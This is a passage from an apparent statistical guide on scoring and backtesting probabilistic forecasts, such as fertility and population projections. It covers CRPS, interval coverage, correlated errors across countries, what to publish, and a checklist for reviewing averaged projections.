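Here y is the outcome, X and X′ are independent draws from the forecast, and E is the average over draws. The first term is the forecast's average distance from the outcome, and the second adjusts for the forecast's spread. Lower scores are better, and the score has the same units as the data.

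Suppose a forecast gives equal chances to 140 and 160, and the outcome is 165. The forecast's average distance from the outcome is 15, and two independent draws from it differ by 10 on average. The CRPS is the first number minus half the second, or 15 − 5 = 10. A forecast of exactly 150 has no spread, so its CRPS is its absolute error, 15. For an averaged projection, the analyst can apply the same formula to simulated draws from the mixture.

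The next table compares three normal forecasts with a mean of 150.

| Standard deviation | Log score if the outcome is 160 | CRPS if 160 | Log score if 190 | CRPS if 190 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | −5.4 | 7.8 | −52.3 | 37.7 |
| 10 | −3.7 | 6.0 | −11.2 | 34.4 |
| 20 | −4.0 | 6.6 | −5.9 | 29.1 |

On both scores, the middle forecast does best at 160 and the widest does best at 190, but the log score penalises the narrow forecast far more heavily for the extreme miss. If a forecast gives the outcome zero probability, the log score is minus infinity, while the CRPS stays finite, as *Evaluating epidemic forecasts in an interval format* (2020) notes. Reporting both is useful because the log score shows overconfidence about extreme outcomes, while the CRPS keeps one bad miss from deciding the comparison.

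*Coverage* is the share of outcomes inside the intervals. If 80 percent intervals contain 16 of 20 outcomes, their coverage is 80 percent, as intended. But if the other four outcomes all fall below the intervals, the forecasts are probably too high. *Evaluating Forecasts with scoringutils in R* (2022) therefore recommends checking the upper and lower limits separately.

In a backtest of the United Nations fertility model, Ciganda and colleagues found that overall coverage was close to the stated levels. But among populations that began with 1.5 to 2.1 births per woman, 19.6 percent of outcomes fell below the 80 percent intervals, about twice the intended 10 percent.

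Width matters because an analyst can raise coverage by widening every interval. The *interval score* combines width and coverage. For an 80 percent interval, it is the width plus ten times the distance by which the outcome falls outside the interval, and lower is better. An interval from 137 to 163 scores 26 if the outcome is 160, and 26 + 70 = 96 if it is 170.

Among intervals with the right coverage, the narrowest are not always the best. Gneiting and Raftery simulated 100,000 forecasts with three kinds of 95 percent interval, all with coverage within 0.1 percentage points of 95 percent. The narrowest kind had an average width of 3.79, but it shrank to a single point when uncertainty was greatest, and it scored 10.6 (lower is better). Another kind averaged 4.00 but scored 9.6, because it widened when the outcome was harder to predict.

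### How little one country can prove

Suppose an analyst has ten independent forecasts, with intervals that truly cover 80 percent of outcomes. The probability of catching nine or more is

10 × 0.8⁹ × 0.2 + 0.8¹⁰ = 0.27 + 0.11 = 0.38

These intervals therefore have a 38 percent chance of appearing to have at least 90 percent coverage. Intervals that do have 90 percent coverage contain eight or fewer outcomes 26 percent of the time.

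*Reliable Statistical Guarantees for Conformal Predictors with Small Datasets* (2025) recommends putting a confidence interval around measured coverage when the test is small. If nine of ten projection intervals contain the actual outcome, the exact 95 percent confidence interval for coverage runs from about 55 to 99.7 percent, so the result rules out very little.

Distinguishing 80 percent coverage from 90 percent takes many more forecasts. With 70 forecasts, an analyst could reject a claim of 90 percent coverage if 12 or more outcomes fell outside their intervals. This rule would wrongly reject intervals with true 90 percent coverage about 4 percent of the time, and would correctly reject the claim about 77 percent of the time if true coverage were 80 percent. Seventy ten-year forecasts over separate periods would span 700 years.

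Higher levels of coverage are even harder to tell apart. For bank risk models, the Bank for International Settlements (BIS 2020) tabulates how many misses to expect in 250 independent forecasts. A model meant to cover 99 percent of outcomes has an 11 percent chance of five or more misses if it is accurate, and a 44 percent chance of four or fewer if it actually covers 98 percent.

Starting a new forecast every year provides few independent tests because the forecast periods overlap. With 60 years of data, a first fit to 20 years and a ten-year horizon, an analyst can make 31 forecasts, but no more than four of them can cover separate periods.

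### Pooling countries

Testing a method on many countries provides more outcomes to check it against than testing it on one. Ciganda and colleagues forecast fertility in 144 populations for fifteen years from 1995, 2000 and 2006. The median percentage error was 9.0 for the United Nations model and 12.6 for continuing each country's recent trend.

But countries experience many of the same shocks. Fosdick and Raftery (2012), in *Regional Probabilistic Fertility Forecasting by Modeling Between-Country Correlations*, studied errors in fertility forecasts one five-year period ahead. For pairs of countries with fewer than three births per woman, the average correlation between errors was 0.37 within a region and 0.09 between regions.

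Even a small correlation between forecast errors greatly reduces the evidence about whether forecasts are too high or too low on average. If every pair of n errors has correlation c, together they provide as much evidence as n/[1 + (n − 1)c] independent errors. The table applies this formula to 50 countries. The last column makes the same adjustment for whether each 80 percent interval contains the outcome, assuming normal errors.

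| Correlation between errors | Independent forecasts, for average error | Independent forecasts, for coverage |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 50 |
| 0.09 | 9 | 40 |
| 0.37 | 2.6 | 9 |
| 0.8 | 1.2 | 2.2 |

Weak correlation affects coverage less because an outcome can fall above or below the interval. In a pandemic or a world war, when the correlation may approach 0.8, fifty countries provide little more evidence than one or two.

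Ignoring the correlation between countries' errors also makes intervals for regional totals too narrow. The fertility model's intervals for individual countries had roughly the right coverage, but when Fosdick and Raftery combined countries and treated the errors as independent, the 80 percent intervals for 22 regions contained only 68 percent of outcomes. Allowing for correlation between neighbouring countries brought coverage closer to the intended level.

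A report should give pooled results by forecast origin and by group as well as in total. In 2006, fertility in Hong Kong, Macao, Taiwan and South Korea was below 1.2 births per woman. All three leading models in the study by Ciganda and colleagues predicted increases, but fertility fell in all four. The study's significance tests treat populations as independent, so Ciganda and colleagues put more trust in the size of a difference and in whether it has the same direction at every origin. This is sensible, although the three forecast periods overlap and so are not fully independent tests either.

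### What to publish

General reporting standards cover part of what a reader needs. *Recommended reporting items for epidemic forecasting and prediction research* (Pollett, Johansson and colleagues, 2021) lists 19 items chosen through several rounds of consultation with modellers and users. These include the data, the code, a benchmark and the number of models considered at each stage. None covers model weights, so a report on an averaged projection needs some additions.

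| What to publish | Why a reader needs it |
|---|---|
| The equation and error term of each candidate, and the reason for leaving others out | The average can include only futures that some candidate allows, and dropping models after seeing their fit hides uncertainty. |
| Priors for the parameters and the models, with units | A wide prior can remove a model's weight without changing its fitted curve. |
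| The weights, with and without the last observation | A large change means that one data point is deciding between the curves. |
| Each model's own forecast | Similar averages can come from models that agree or from models that contradict each other. |
| The between-model share of the variance at each horizon | A small share at a long horizon may mean that the candidates are too alike, or that the average does not cover the shape of the curve. |
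| The median and other quantiles as well as the mean, as numbers | The mean may fall between two clusters or depend on one explosive model, and nobody can score a graph accurately. |
| Events that no candidate allows | The stated probabilities hold only if these events do not occur. |
| Backtest scores by origin, with the benchmarks | An overall average can hide a failure in the period most like the future. |
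| A dated copy of the forecast, the data and the code | Readers can confirm that the forecast came before the outcome, and can repeat the calculation. |

In the census example, refitting without the 1910 count lowers the logistic-type model's weight only from 0.91 to 0.88, but it lowers the model's ceiling from 182 to 171 million. The forecasts therefore need the same check as the weights.

Missing equations make a model hard to check. Susmann and colleagues tried to write two well-known models of child mortality in a common notation. For one, they found no mathematical description of a smoothing step. An equation also seemed to lack a term, and they received no clarification from its authors, so they had to assume the omission was a mistake.

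The life expectancy projections by Kontis and colleagues show that a large study can meet most of these requirements. They published the weights, the between-model share for each country, the results of leaving out groups of models, and the code. But their warning about unexpected events is broad. They could have explained more precisely what the probabilities left out by stating that none of the 21 models included a pandemic.

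### How to review a projection

A reviewer should start with the checks that need no computation, because an error there can make the rest irrelevant.

1. **Scope.** Find out what the analyst averaged over. If every candidate uses the same growth curve, reject any claim that the interval includes uncertainty about the curve's shape.
2. **Comparability.** Check that all the models predict the same observations on the same scale. If one likelihood is for the logarithm of the series and lacks the correction, reject the weights.
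3. **Priors.** Simulate a few series from each model's priors. Reject the weights if a parameter that only some models contain has an improper prior, or if the simulated changes are absurd.
4. **Long-run forecasts.** Plot every candidate over the full horizon. Reject the projection if it breaks a known limit, such as a literacy rate above 100 percent, or if the candidates leave out a plausible future that would change the decision.
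5. **Stability.** Recompute the weights and forecasts without the last observation and under other reasonable priors. If the central projection moves by more than about half the width of its own 80 percent interval, reject the single averaged figure and ask for the separate forecasts instead.
6. **Past performance.** Reject the method for this horizon if it loses clearly to a simple benchmark at most origins, provided the forecast periods are reasonably separate. Reject the intervals if 80 percent intervals catch five or fewer of ten independent outcomes, which would happen by chance only about 3 percent of the time.

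The threshold of half the interval's width is a rule of thumb, and a reviewer may want a stricter one when mistakes would have serious consequences. A well-calibrated 80 percent interval misses about one outcome in five, so a single miss is not a reason to reject a projection.
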